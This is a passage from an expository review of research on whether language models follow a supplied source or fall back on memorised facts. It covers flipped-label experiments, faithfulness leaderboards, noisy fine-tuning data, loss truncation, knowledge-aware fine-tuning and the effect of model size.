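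When the labels were flipped, accuracy barely fell in the small models and often stayed above 50 per cent. In text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, it fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent, so the model followed the flipped labels more than three quarters of the time. The cleanest comparison is within PaLM, a family of Google models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Accuracy in that family fell as low as 31 per cent. Lu and colleagues point out that larger models presumably have stronger associations between favourable reviews and the word "positive", so the argument from memorisation would predict the opposite result.

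Size can't be the whole explanation. When labels were flipped, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (about 175 billion parameters) fell to chance but not clearly below it. Lu and colleagues count every GPT-3 model as "small" because they all behaved alike, which makes the finding that only large models follow flipped labels partly circular. OpenAI has also never published the size of text-davinci-002.

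Post-training matters too. Google's instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never scored below the level of guessing, even at 540 billion parameters. As a remedy, *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) proposes fine-tuning a model on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that it has to work out their meaning from the prompt. After this fine-tuning, models of every size followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones did, although the fine-tuning examples contained no flipped labels.

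More recent small models still fail the test. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they gave the flipped label for 51.6 per cent of the film reviews in one collection and 52.6 per cent in another, little better than chance. The paper also stresses that no answer matched both the true label and the flipped one, but this was inevitable because the two labels are opposites.

Following labels is a different task from following facts in a document. The writer of a prompt can set labels at will, so a model can write "negative" for reviews it still classifies as favourable without giving up anything it has memorised about the world. A passage reporting that the United States declared war on Taiwan, however, makes a claim that a well-informed reader has reason to doubt. The prompts also demonstrate the new labels 32 times, whereas a document may state a fact only once, and in the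 capitals experiments, repeating a false sentence even once made models follow it more often.

Larger models aren't always better at following a prompt, even when it changes only a convention, such as the meaning of a symbol. McKenzie and colleagues found that larger models did worse when π was redefined as 462. The experiment with flipped labels shows that a stronger association from pretraining doesn't always override the prompt, but it doesn't show how often a memorised fact overrides a document.

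### Answers from German public documents

Misreading is easier to study with true documents. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a set of tests for the German public sector, asked 39 models to answer questions from Wikipedia passages, short extracts from public-sector documents and the full texts of three laws. A judge model, GPT-4o Mini, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the text:

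faithfulness = claims the text supports / all claims in the answer

An answer with four claims, one of them unsupported, scores 0.75. Dalerci and colleagues averaged the scores over the three collections and grouped the models by size.

| Parameters | Models | Mean faithfulness | Mean overall score for question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70 billion | 8 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 20 to 70 billion | 9 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
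| Up to 20 billion | 22 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The models above 70 billion parameters all scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Those in the smallest class ranged from 0.20, for the 1.7-billion-parameter Smollm2, to 0.81, for Microsoft's Phi-4, which equalled the average of the largest class. A small model can evidently be faithful, but buyers can't assume that any given one is. Most of the gain comes between the small and medium classes, which differ by 0.15, while the medium and large classes differ by 0.05.

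The reading view predicts this pattern, and some details suggest that the weakest models fail because they lack skill. In the same set of tests, a Smollm model of that size wrote less than 40 per cent of its summaries in German, though the prompts were in German, and its answers to questions were 52 times as long as the reference answers. A model that rambles like this will make many unsupported claims whatever it has memorised.

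However, the comparison includes different model families, and the small models differ from the large ones in more than size. Nine of the 39 models can read no more than about 8,000 tokens at once, and most of these are small and old. They did worse even on passages of a few hundred words, where the limit made no difference. Some of the gap between the small and large models could therefore reflect older training methods.

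The evidence on lost detail is also less clear than it looks. Qwen3-4B ranked first overall on the short extracts but 20th on the full laws, which average more than 5,500 words. Dalerci and colleagues examined its answers and found systematic errors in extracting information from the long texts. Its faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.63, but the average across all 39 models fell almost as far, from 0.76 to 0.54, so Qwen3-4B remained more faithful than average on the laws. Some of the reference answers, which came from ministry websites, also may not follow from the laws.

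The scores are rough as well. The judge, GPT-4o Mini, often marked paraphrases and simple inferences as unsupported. On a sample of 200 answers, it gave an average score of 0.82, while a Mistral judge gave 0.90. Agreement among three judges was 0.51 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.67. The gap of 0.20 between the largest and smallest classes is probably too wide to result from the choice of judge, but the gap of 0.05 between large and medium models might.

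Another of the results fits the argument from memorisation better. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B came first on whether its answers matched the reference facts but only 17th on faithfulness. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that its answers were accurate but included inferences the text did not support. Such additions needn't conflict with the source or come from misreading it, so the formula for drift has no place for them. It needs another term, a, for the share of answers whose only fault is an unsupported addition:

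D = c × h + m + a

### Additions to a true source

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, measured how much models add from memory when given a source. They split each of 200 Wikipedia articles into 50 short sentences, each stating one fact. They then gave nine models between 2 and 50 of an article's sentences and the prompt "With this information, tell me about" followed by the topic. A program split each response in the same way and checked whether each sentence followed from those supplied. The researchers counted any that did not as coming from memory.

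The models are now old, but they include several from the same developers. The table gives the share of the response that, by this measure, came from memory.

| Model | 10 sentences supplied | 50 sentences supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 42% | 31% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 28% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50% | 34% |
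| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 33% |
| Phi-3 | 76% | 51% |

When given ten sentences to work from, the larger Llama and Mistral models added less from memory than the smaller ones. In Claude 3 the order was reversed, assuming that Haiku is the smallest model and Opus the largest, as Anthropic's naming suggests. With 50 sentences most of the differences shrank, and every model except Phi-3 drew about 30 per cent of its response from memory, which is too uniform to support a strong effect of size in either direction.

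Tao and colleagues also report that larger models hallucinated less. They checked the sentences that models wrote from memory against Wikipedia, and larger models got more of them right. This is a gain in factuality but not in faithfulness, though a test that counts only false statements as errors can't distinguish the two.

The request in this experiment left the models free to use what they knew. On 20 of the topics, the researchers also told the models to use only the text provided, and the models then added very little from memory. Much of the 30 per cent was therefore due to the loose wording of the original request. If larger models are better at following strict instructions, as the reading view holds, they should add less from memory when asked not to.

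### Summaries and grounded answers

Public leaderboards test this on commercial models. Vectara, which sells software for searching documents and answering questions from them, relaunched its summarization leaderboard in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts each model to use only the passage, make no inferences and leave its own knowledge aside. A detection program gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

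Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model by commercial standards, had the lowest rate at 3.3 per cent. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, and IBM's far smaller Granite 4 were both close behind Flash-Lite. On this evidence, size is a poor guide to how faithfully a recent model summarises.

Tests of grounded answering, in which a model has to answer a request from a long document, give a somewhat different picture. Google DeepMind (2024) explains how its FACTS Grounding test works. Several judge models first decide whether a response properly answers the request, and then whether the document fully supports it. A response has to pass both stages, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sets the results of an updated version beside a test of factual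 questions without a source, which amounts to closed-book recall. These are the eight models with the best overall scores, in order of grounding:

| Model | Grounding | Questions without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
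| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash are the closest thing here to larger and smaller versions of the same model, though Google publishes neither size. Pro answered twice as many questions from memory and scored 4.3 points higher on grounding, a difference just outside the margins of error. Pro's greater knowledge did not prevent it from sticking to a document. Gemini 3 Pro knows even more, but it scored about 5 points lower on grounding than 2.5 Pro.

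Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two columns is only about +0.12. The list probably understates any real correlation because it includes only models with high overall scores, so a model that scores low in one column must score high elsewhere to appear. Even so, the list shows no sign that the best-informed commercial models are the least faithful.

The advantage of Gemini 2.5 Pro over Flash disappears on another test. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vectara added a second leaderboard because of weaknesses in programs that detect hallucinations. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents found by a search.) The new leaderboard uses a language model as the judge and shows it human-annotated examples. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination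 rates of 6.3 per cent for Flash and 6.7 per cent for Pro. Among open-weight models, Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a rate of 17.0 per cent, between the rates of two models about three times its size, Llama 3.3 70B (16.4 per cent) and Qwen2.5-72B (20.7 per cent).

The leaderboards also show high hallucination rates for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. On Vectara's summaries, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 is the most informative case because DeepSeek built it on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two have the same size and pretraining. According to CryptoNewz's *DeepSeek-R1 Hallucinates 4x More Than V3*, Vectara measured a rate of 14.3 per cent for R1, nearly four times that of V3. Vectara's analysts put this down to "overhelping", meaning that R1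 adds details, some of them true, that the passage lacks. The term a is much larger for R1 than for V3, even though the models are the same size.

Reasoning does not always harm faithfulness. On the leaderboard with the annotated examples, three reasoning models (both Gemini 2.5 models and an updated R1) had the lowest rates of unfaithfulness among the twelve models on the poster. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* ranked GPT-5 in its reasoning mode best of 37 models on a mixture of factual errors and departures from the supplied text. In the FACTS results, GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high on grounding as o3, an earlier reasoning model from the same company. What a developer rewards in post-training seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

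All these leaderboard results date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The results can't settle the effect of size, because most of the models' sizes are undisclosed. They do count slightly against the reading view, because the large and consistent advantage that Dalerci and colleagues found over the weakest small models doesn't continue among models that all read well.

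### Questions that need both memory and the source

In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a model must remember one fact to find another in the text. For example, a model might be asked to name the favourite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*. It has to recall that Albert Camus wrote the novel, then find a sentence about Camus's favourite thing hidden in a long run of unrelated essays. The harder versions also include up to three similar sentences about other people.

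Simply finding a hidden sentence is easy for current models, and even those with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored above 98 per cent. The combined task was much harder. With three distracting sentences and room for an answer of 64 tokens, the average scores were:

| Family | Smaller model | Middle model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 74.4 (8B) | – | 74.7 (70B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.0 (7B) | 85.6 (14B) | 98.9 (72B) |

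The score rose steeply with size in Qwen2.5 but stayed almost the same in Llama 3.1, even with nearly nine times as many parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't always better at combining memory with a long text.

The choice of questions may explain part of the contrast. The experimenters kept only facts that Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model could already recall, so the larger Llama model had little to gain from a better memory. They did not check whether the Qwen models could recall the same facts. Some of the improvement in Qwen2.5 may therefore come from larger models recognising more of the authors, which would be a gain in memory rather than reading. The flat result for Llama is harder to reconcile with the view that reading improves with size, because both Llama models could probably recall whom to look for and the larger one was hardly better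 at finding the right sentence.

The limit on response length also affected the scores. With a 32-token limit and no distracting sentences in the text, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64 and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 86. The larger model's output began with a statement that the text did not contain the answer, and the limit cut it off before it gave one. With 64 tokens, the larger model's score rose to 94.

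In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and the Mistral model passages that contradicted what the models had memorised, surrounded by growing amounts of irrelevant text. Both models relied on memory more often as the text grew longer. Changing how the models track word positions made them better at finding answers in a document, but worse at answering from memory when the document didn't help. This did not alter the parameter count, so a model's balance between source and memory can shift without a change in its size.

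## The case that noisy fine-tuning data teaches models to ignore the source

The third view, Filippova's, is that unfaithfulness comes mostly from noisy targets, which are reference outputs in the fine-tuning data that contain more than their sources support. In its pure form, this view predicts that large and small models would be about equally faithful after training on clean examples, and that cleaning the data would improve faithfulness more than changing model size.

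### How one noisy target changes a model

In an invented training pair, the source gives a name, Clara Voss, and a profession, architect. The reference output is "Clara Voss is an architect from Lübeck." The source supports everything in that sentence except the birthplace.

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one step of the output is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the continuation in the reference. The loss is 0 if the model was certain of that continuation, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training lowers the loss by changing the scores (logits) behind these probabilities. Differentiating the loss gives the strength of the push on each score:

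upward push on the reference continuation = 1 − p

downward push on any other continuation = that continuation's own probability

We can treat "from Lübeck" as a single continuation for now. Suppose a large model has memorised where Voss was born and gives this continuation a probability of 0.6, while a small model has not and gives it 0.02.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the birthplace, p | 0.02 | 0.60 |
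| Loss, −ln p | 3.91 | 0.51 |
| Upward push on its score, 1 − p | 0.98 | 0.40 |

Training pushes the small model about two and a half times as hard, but this doesn't show that noisy targets do more harm to small models, because the strength of the push doesn't determine what a model learns. Several different changes to the parameters, which all training examples share, would make "from Lübeck" more probable. One is to memorise that this architect comes from Lübeck, which helps with no other example. Another is to acquire a general tendency to add memorised facts about a person, which helps with every noisy target whose extra fact the model has already memorised. Only the large model can produce this target through that tendency, because the small one has no memorised birthplace to add.

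Splitting the addition into two steps makes the difference clearer. After "architect", the model must first write "from" instead of a full stop, and then name the town. Suppose both models give "from" a probability of 0.8, and the large model then gives "Lübeck" 0.75 and the small one 0.025. The products are 0.6 and 0.02, as before. The push towards "from" is now 0.2 in both models, and the push towards "Lübeck" is 0.25 in the large model and 0.975 in the small one. Both models are therefore pushed equally towards naming a town, and the extra push on the small model only affects which town it names. If the push towards naming a town became a habit, both models would add birthplaces equally often, but the large model's additions would mostly be true and the small model's mostly guesses.

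This argument is theoretical. It assumes that the two models start out equally likely to write "from", although a model that has memorised a birthplace may well be more likely to mention one. It also assumes that the training updates from single examples add up to a general tendency, which needs testing.

### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, argue that the loss function makes models vulnerable to noise. Because the loss has no upper limit, a model that gave a single reference output a probability of zero would have an infinite loss, however well it did on the rest. A model therefore has to give some probability to every kind of output in the data, including outputs that the source does not support.

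In a sample of 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news article text paired with headlines, 35 per cent contained facts missing from the text. One headline put a Microsoft software release on a Thursday, though the text named no day. A model that learns to write "Thursday" there will also add days of the week to other headlines. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for those the text supported. More than 80 per cent of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts.

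Loss truncation, the proposed remedy, treats high loss as a sign of noise. The model first trains on all the data, because losses mean little at the start of training and a badly supported headline can still teach fluent writing. After that, the program uses recent losses to set a threshold that only a chosen fraction c of examples exceed, and skips those examples. Headlines from the resulting model were rated about as factually accurate as human-written ones, while headlines from models trained in the ordinary way were rated lower.

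Kang and Hashimoto also prove a guarantee. Let T measure how well the best possible classifier could tell the model's outputs from human ones, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Let K be the divergence between the model and the data that remain after truncation, which is 0 for a perfect fit. Then

T² ≤ K/2 + 2c + c²

If a model fits 90 per cent of the data perfectly and gives the other 10 per cent a probability of zero, dropping that 10 per cent guarantees that T is at most √0.21, or about 0.46. This bound is loose, since the true value is 0.1. Without truncation, K would be infinite and the corresponding formula would put no limit on T.

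Loss truncation may work less well as models grow, because it depends on noisy examples having a high loss. The Voss example has a loss of 3.91 in the small model but only 0.51 in the large one, so a cut-off that removed it from the small model's training would probably leave it in the large model's. The remaining noisy targets would be the ones whose extra facts the model already knew, which are the most likely to encourage it to add facts from memory. Kang and Hashimoto used standard summarisation models of the time, for which this was less of a concern.

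### Models that add more than their training data

If noise were the whole cause, models would depart from their sources about as often as their training data do. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) compared the two rates for dialogue in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. They used three datasets of conversations in which people had a relevant text in front of them as they replied. Two linguists judged 200 human replies from each dataset, then replies from three models fine-tuned on the same data. GPT-2 received the text and the conversation so far. DoHA, which builds on BART, processes the two separately. CTRL is GPT-2 with extra control tokens that steer it towards objective, supported replies. The table gives the share of replies with at least some unsupported content.

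| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Well over half of the human replies were noisy, and GPT-2 and DoHA added unsupported content more often than people did. Dziri and colleagues conclude that both the data and the models contribute to the problem.

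The models themselves may amplify noise less than the results suggest, because the sampling method can also amplify it. Dziri and colleagues sampled each word from the smallest set of most probable words that together held at least 60 per cent of the probability. Suppose a model matched the frequencies in its training data exactly, and gave a 62 per cent chance to a word that begins an unsupported addition and 38 per cent to a word that ends the reply. The sampling method would discard the second word, so the model would make an unsupported addition every time. Real replies depend on many such choices, so the effect would be weaker, but still in the observed direction.

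CTRL's results show that noisy data need not produce an unfaithful model. On Wizard of Wikipedia, its rate of unsupported replies was less than half that of ordinary GPT-2, which has the same underlying network and learned from the same conversations. However, the linguists rated 42 per cent of CTRL's replies on that dataset as supported but uncooperative, mostly because they copied chunks of the text without responding to the conversation. On the other two datasets, CTRL's rate of unsupported replies fell only to about the human rate.

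Much of the noise in these datasets also has little to do with memorised facts. In each one, more than half of the unsupported human replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. A model can learn to write that it loves a band without memorising anything about the band. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning data can teach a model to go beyond its source, but weaker evidence about why a model would answer "Germany" when the passage names Taiwan.

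### Training on passages that lack the answer

In question answering, a target is noisy if the passage doesn't contain the answer that the model has to give. Longpre and colleagues varied this noise directly by fine-tuning T5 on passages from further down a search system's ranking instead of the top one. The lower-ranked passages contained the answer less often, and training on them raised the memorisation ratio. This happened both with a search system that compares the meanings of question and passage and with one that compares their words.

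This is direct evidence that noise in training causes reliance on memory, because the experimenters changed the passages themselves. They compared model sizes using only imperfectly retrieved passages, so the comparison doesn't show whether the size trend would hold with clean training.

They also tested a model that could only answer by selecting words from the passage, and trained it on passages that always contained the answer. Its memorisation ratio was negligible, as expected, because the original answer no longer appeared in the passage. Yet on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it chose something other than the planted answer at least 15 per cent of the time, so preventing it from answering from memory did not guarantee accurate reading.

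Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, tested much larger models: T5 at 3 and about 11 billion parameters, and PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion. All five pretrained models could answer the test questions from memory, so each had a memorised answer that could conflict with the altered passage. The researchers altered the passages by having T5 propose a plausible false answer and replacing every occurrence of the true answer with it. For example, "Hungary" became "Russia" in a passage about the meeting that dissolved the Warsaw Pact. They counted a response as following the passage if it contained more than 80 per cent of the words in the planted answer, excluding common words such as "the".

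Li and colleagues found that the larger models followed the altered passages less often, even though they did better on ordinary questions. This was true both after fine-tuning and in pretrained models with no fine-tuning. The result for pretrained models is the most serious difficulty for the noise view, because noise in fine-tuning data can't explain a trend that exists before fine-tuning.

A defender of the view could answer that pretraining text is noisy in the same sense. Ordinary prose constantly introduces facts that the preceding sentences don't support, so a base model is trained extensively to supply them. That may be true, but it broadens the view considerably. If the noise is just the normal introduction of new facts, it can't be cleaned up, and the explanation becomes hard to distinguish from the argument that larger models memorise more.

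Better reading could also explain some of the trend. In one altered passage, Roger Waters reunites with his "Rolling Stones" bandmates Mason, Wright and David Gilmour. A model that recognises these names as members of Pink Floyd has evidence within the passage that something is wrong. This might help to explain why the trend appeared here and vanished in *Memory vs. Context?* when base models received a coherent passage that elaborated the falsehood.

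### Knowledge-aware fine-tuning

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, which teaches a model when to use a passage and when to fall back on memory. Longpre and colleagues had already added altered passages to training data. Li and colleagues also added irrelevant passages and changed the answer the model was trained to give when it received one.

| Passage in the training example | Target output |
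|---|---|
| Contains the answer | The correct answer, with a note that it comes from the passage |
| Altered to support a false answer | The false answer, with the same note |
| Irrelevant to the question | The answer the pretrained model gives from memory, with a note that the passage is irrelevant |
| No passage | The answer the pretrained model gives from memory, with a note that there is no passage |

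The third row departs most from ordinary practice. Most question-answering datasets require the correct answer whether or not the passage contains it. If the passage lacks the answer and the model doesn't know it either, p is low, the push is strong, and reading the passage more carefully won't reduce the loss. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning uses an answer the model would already have given, so p is higher and the push is weaker. Writing the note also requires the model to judge whether the passage is relevant.

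After this training, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM followed altered passages 24 times as often as it did after noisy fine-tuning, and did about as well on regular passages. Because the higher rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, the rate after noisy fine-tuning must have been about 4 per cent at most. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM followed 15 per cent after the same noisy training, so the larger model was much less faithful.

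The method also made the 540-billion-parameter model six times as good at not taking an answer from an irrelevant passage. Models fine-tuned only on passages that contained the answer followed altered passages more often than models given noisy fine-tuning, but they became the worst at ignoring irrelevant passages, which they had never met in training. The false answers did not replace the true ones in memory. On the training questions without a passage, the largest PaLM gave the false answer 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent before the training.

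One practical drawback is that each model needs its own dataset, because the targets include the model's own answers from memory. The test and training passages also came from much the same procedure, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to other kinds of conflict.

### Clean examples that make the source unnecessary

Training data can weaken a model's reliance on the source even when it contains no unsupported statements. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) instruction-tuned three base models of about 7 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral families. Every 50 steps, they tested each model on prompts that conflicted with what it had memorised, including altered biographies, invented accounts of world events and requests to give a famous quotation a new ending.

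In Llama 2, the share of answers that followed the source rose from 30 to 60 per cent early in training and then fell to about 35 per cent. Scores on standard tests kept improving after the fall began. The same rise and fall occurred in the other two models and with three instruction datasets. Adding an instruction to answer only from the supplied text did not prevent it. Llama 2's reliance on the source ended slightly above where it began, so comparing only the base model with the finished one would miss most of the change.

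Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by filtering the training data:

- About 5 per cent of the examples in Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets, mentioned countries or their capitals. Removing them did not stop the decline on questions about capitals, so the model was not simply memorising the facts in the test.
- Only about 30 per cent of Alpaca's examples came with a source. Training on these alone did not stop the decline either.
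- Training on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain every answer word for word, also produced a decline.
- Removing the quarter of examples whose targets the model could best predict without the source almost eliminated the decline in Alpaca and eliminated it in SQuAD.

Fine-tuning examples can teach a model to ignore the source even when they contain no noise. In one example, the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for, and the source is an overview of his career. The source fully supports the target answer, but a model that has already memorised the answer can reduce its loss without using the source.

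The push of 1 − p explains why reliance on the source rises at first and then falls. Early in training, the model gives a low probability to answers that appear only in the source, so those examples push hardest and the model learns to use the source. Their push then weakens, and the examples that the model can answer from memory have more influence and move it back towards memory. Goyal and colleagues prove this for a simplified single-layer network, in which the source's answer becomes more likely relative to the memorised one after the first training step and less likely after the second. Attention to the source also rose and fell in Llama 2, but they do not treat this as proof that the same process occurs in a full network.

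These results suggest that removing unsupported statements from the data may not be enough to make a model faithful to its source. They also suggest that model size could matter even when the data are clean. A larger model has memorised more, so it can answer more of the examples without reading the source, and the same dataset would therefore give it more practice in using its memory. Goyal and colleagues could not test this prediction because their models were all about the same size.

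Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation drops targets that the model predicts poorly with the source. The filter from Goyal and colleagues does almost the opposite, dropping targets that the model predicts well without the source. If a noisy target adds a fact the model has already memorised, like Lübeck for the large model, loss truncation could keep it and Goyal and colleagues' filter could remove it.

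Altered passages helped less here than in Li and colleagues' experiments. When Goyal and colleagues enlarged the Alpaca dataset by 10 per cent with these passages, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better at changing the ends of quotations. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76 to 62 per cent.

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) proposes a related explanation. In three instruction datasets, few examples depended on text the user supplied, so a model could learn to give such text less weight. The researchers added a special token to the examples that did depend on the user's text. The trained models then did better on tasks that required supplied text when the prompt included this token. The decline that Goyal and colleagues saw after training only on examples with a source is compatible with this explanation, because many of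 those examples could be answered without reading the source.

The form of the source matters too. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three model families. Instruction tuning made the models more likely to reject a bare false statement, but they still accepted the same falsehood when it appeared in a coherent passage. In these models, at least, instruction tuning did not produce a general distrust of supplied text.

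### Training on facts the model does not know

For the small model in the Voss example, the birthplace is a new fact. Researchers have often conjectured that such targets teach a model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions with no source. They asked the model each question many times with different prompts and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

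The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. They did almost no harm while it had learned only a few of them, but longer training did damage. When the fine-tuning data was all unknown facts, accuracy on other questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent once it had learned the whole set.

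Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a dataset that was half unknown. The model then answered fewer than 60 per cent of the test questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8 per cent however long training lasted. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent as training continued.

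The harm extended to kinds of fact that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For instance, learning unknown facts about where places are could increase errors about who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues take this to suggest that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without knowledge.

A later experiment points to a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers. The model knew nothing about either kind beforehand, so if the damage came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should have been equally harmful. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy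 on real places by 39 percentage points, while the identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. Partly random names lowered it by an amount in between.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with similar facts already stored in the network. In their model of this process, the chance of forgetting an old fact falls as the following quantity rises:

m / (η √(S/d))

Here m is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest, η is the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), S is the total overlap between the old fact's subject and the new facts' subjects, and d is the number of dimensions in which the network represents those subjects. Larger networks usually have a larger d, and if they also store facts more firmly, they will have a larger m. Both would protect a large model's memory. The experiments showed the same broad pattern in models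 of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, but were not designed to measure an effect of size.

The random identifiers don't rule out a learned habit. A model could learn to guess only when a question looks like the ones in training, and questions about random identifiers look odd. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that pushing a model towards one unfamiliar target makes it more likely to add facts in general. For the small model, some of the push towards "Lübeck" might instead damage what it knows about other people. Both studies measured errors in answers without a source, so they bear more directly on factuality than on faithfulness.

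### Noise and size in the same experiment

Li and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of noise from that of model size. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and three of PaLM with several methods, including noisy fine-tuning and training only on passages that contained the answer. With more than one of these methods, larger models ignored altered passages more often. But the methods also differ in the kinds of passage they include, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

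In a second comparison, they fine-tuned T5 (about 11 billion parameters) and PaLM (62 billion) on data with four levels of noise, none of which included altered passages. The table shows the share of altered test passages that each model then followed.

| Fine-tuning data, from most to least noisy | T5, 11B | PaLM, 62B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer required whatever the passage | 37% | 15% |
| Knowledge-aware targets, with any passage containing the answer's words treated as relevant | 51% | 20% |
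| Knowledge-aware targets, with a stricter test of relevance | 54% | 33% |
| The same, without the TriviaQA questions, whose passages came from a search system | 69% | 52% |

Reducing the noise increased the share of passages followed in both models, by 32 percentage points in T5 and by 37 in PaLM, where the share more than tripled. But PaLM remained less faithful than T5 at every noise level, and the gap narrowed only from 22 points to 17. If noise were the sole cause of the difference, the gap should have narrowed much more. The figures fit better with two causes, and noise is the easier one to remove.

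However, T5 and PaLM differ in design and pretraining data as well as size, so the remaining gap may not be due to size. The four levels also differ in more than noise. The first step changes the answers required for irrelevant passages, and the last removes the entire dataset that the altered test passages came from. Some noise probably remained even after the last step.

None of these studies varied only the amount of noise across several sizes of one model family. Mahapatra and Garain's study and another on data-to-text generation compare model sizes, but they sort test items by noise rather than varying it in training. A simple experiment would be to fine-tune all four of Longpre and colleagues' T5 sizes on passages that always contain the answer, and again on passages that lack it in a quarter and in half of cases. If noise causes larger models to rely more on memory, the four sizes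 should have similar memorisation ratios after clean training. If firmer memories are the cause, the ratio should still rise with size, by about as much as after noisy training. A gap that is small after clean training and widens as noise increases would mean that larger models learn more readily from noisy examples to answer from memory.

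## Do larger models prefer their memory, or do they only know more?

In many tests with planted falsehoods, larger models give the memorised answer more often. This looks like a growing preference for memory, but a model cannot fall back on a fact it never learned. The share of memorised answers is therefore a product of two factors:

P(memorised answer) = P(knows the fact) × P(holds to it, given that it knows it)

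Only the second factor, the holding rate, measures a model's preference for its memory. Suppose a small model knows 20 per cent of the facts in a test and holds to 30 per cent of those when the source contradicts them, while a large model knows 80 per cent and holds to 20 per cent of those.

small model: 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

large model: 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16

The large model gives the memorised answer nearly three times as often as the small one, although it is more likely to give up a fact it knows. The memorisation ratio doesn't show this second difference. If both models follow the source in every other case, the ratio is 0.06 for the small model and 0.16 for the large one. Du and colleagues likewise point out that a low ratio can mean either that a model follows its source or that it never knew the original answer.

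### Which questions to keep

Discarding the questions a model can't answer solves this only if the model has to answer them from memory. Longpre and colleagues' filter supplied the unaltered passage, so a model can pass it just by reading. If both models in the example read perfectly, the filter removes nothing and the figures stay at 6 and 16 per cent.

Asking the questions without a passage first, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes it possible to keep only the facts each model knows. In the example, this gives the holding rates of 30 and 20 per cent. But the two models are then tested on different questions. The small model knows mostly famous facts, while the large model also knows more obscure ones, which it may hold to less firmly. The invented figures below, for a test of 100 questions, fit the same example.

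| | Questions | Small model holds to | Large model holds to |
|---|---|---|---|
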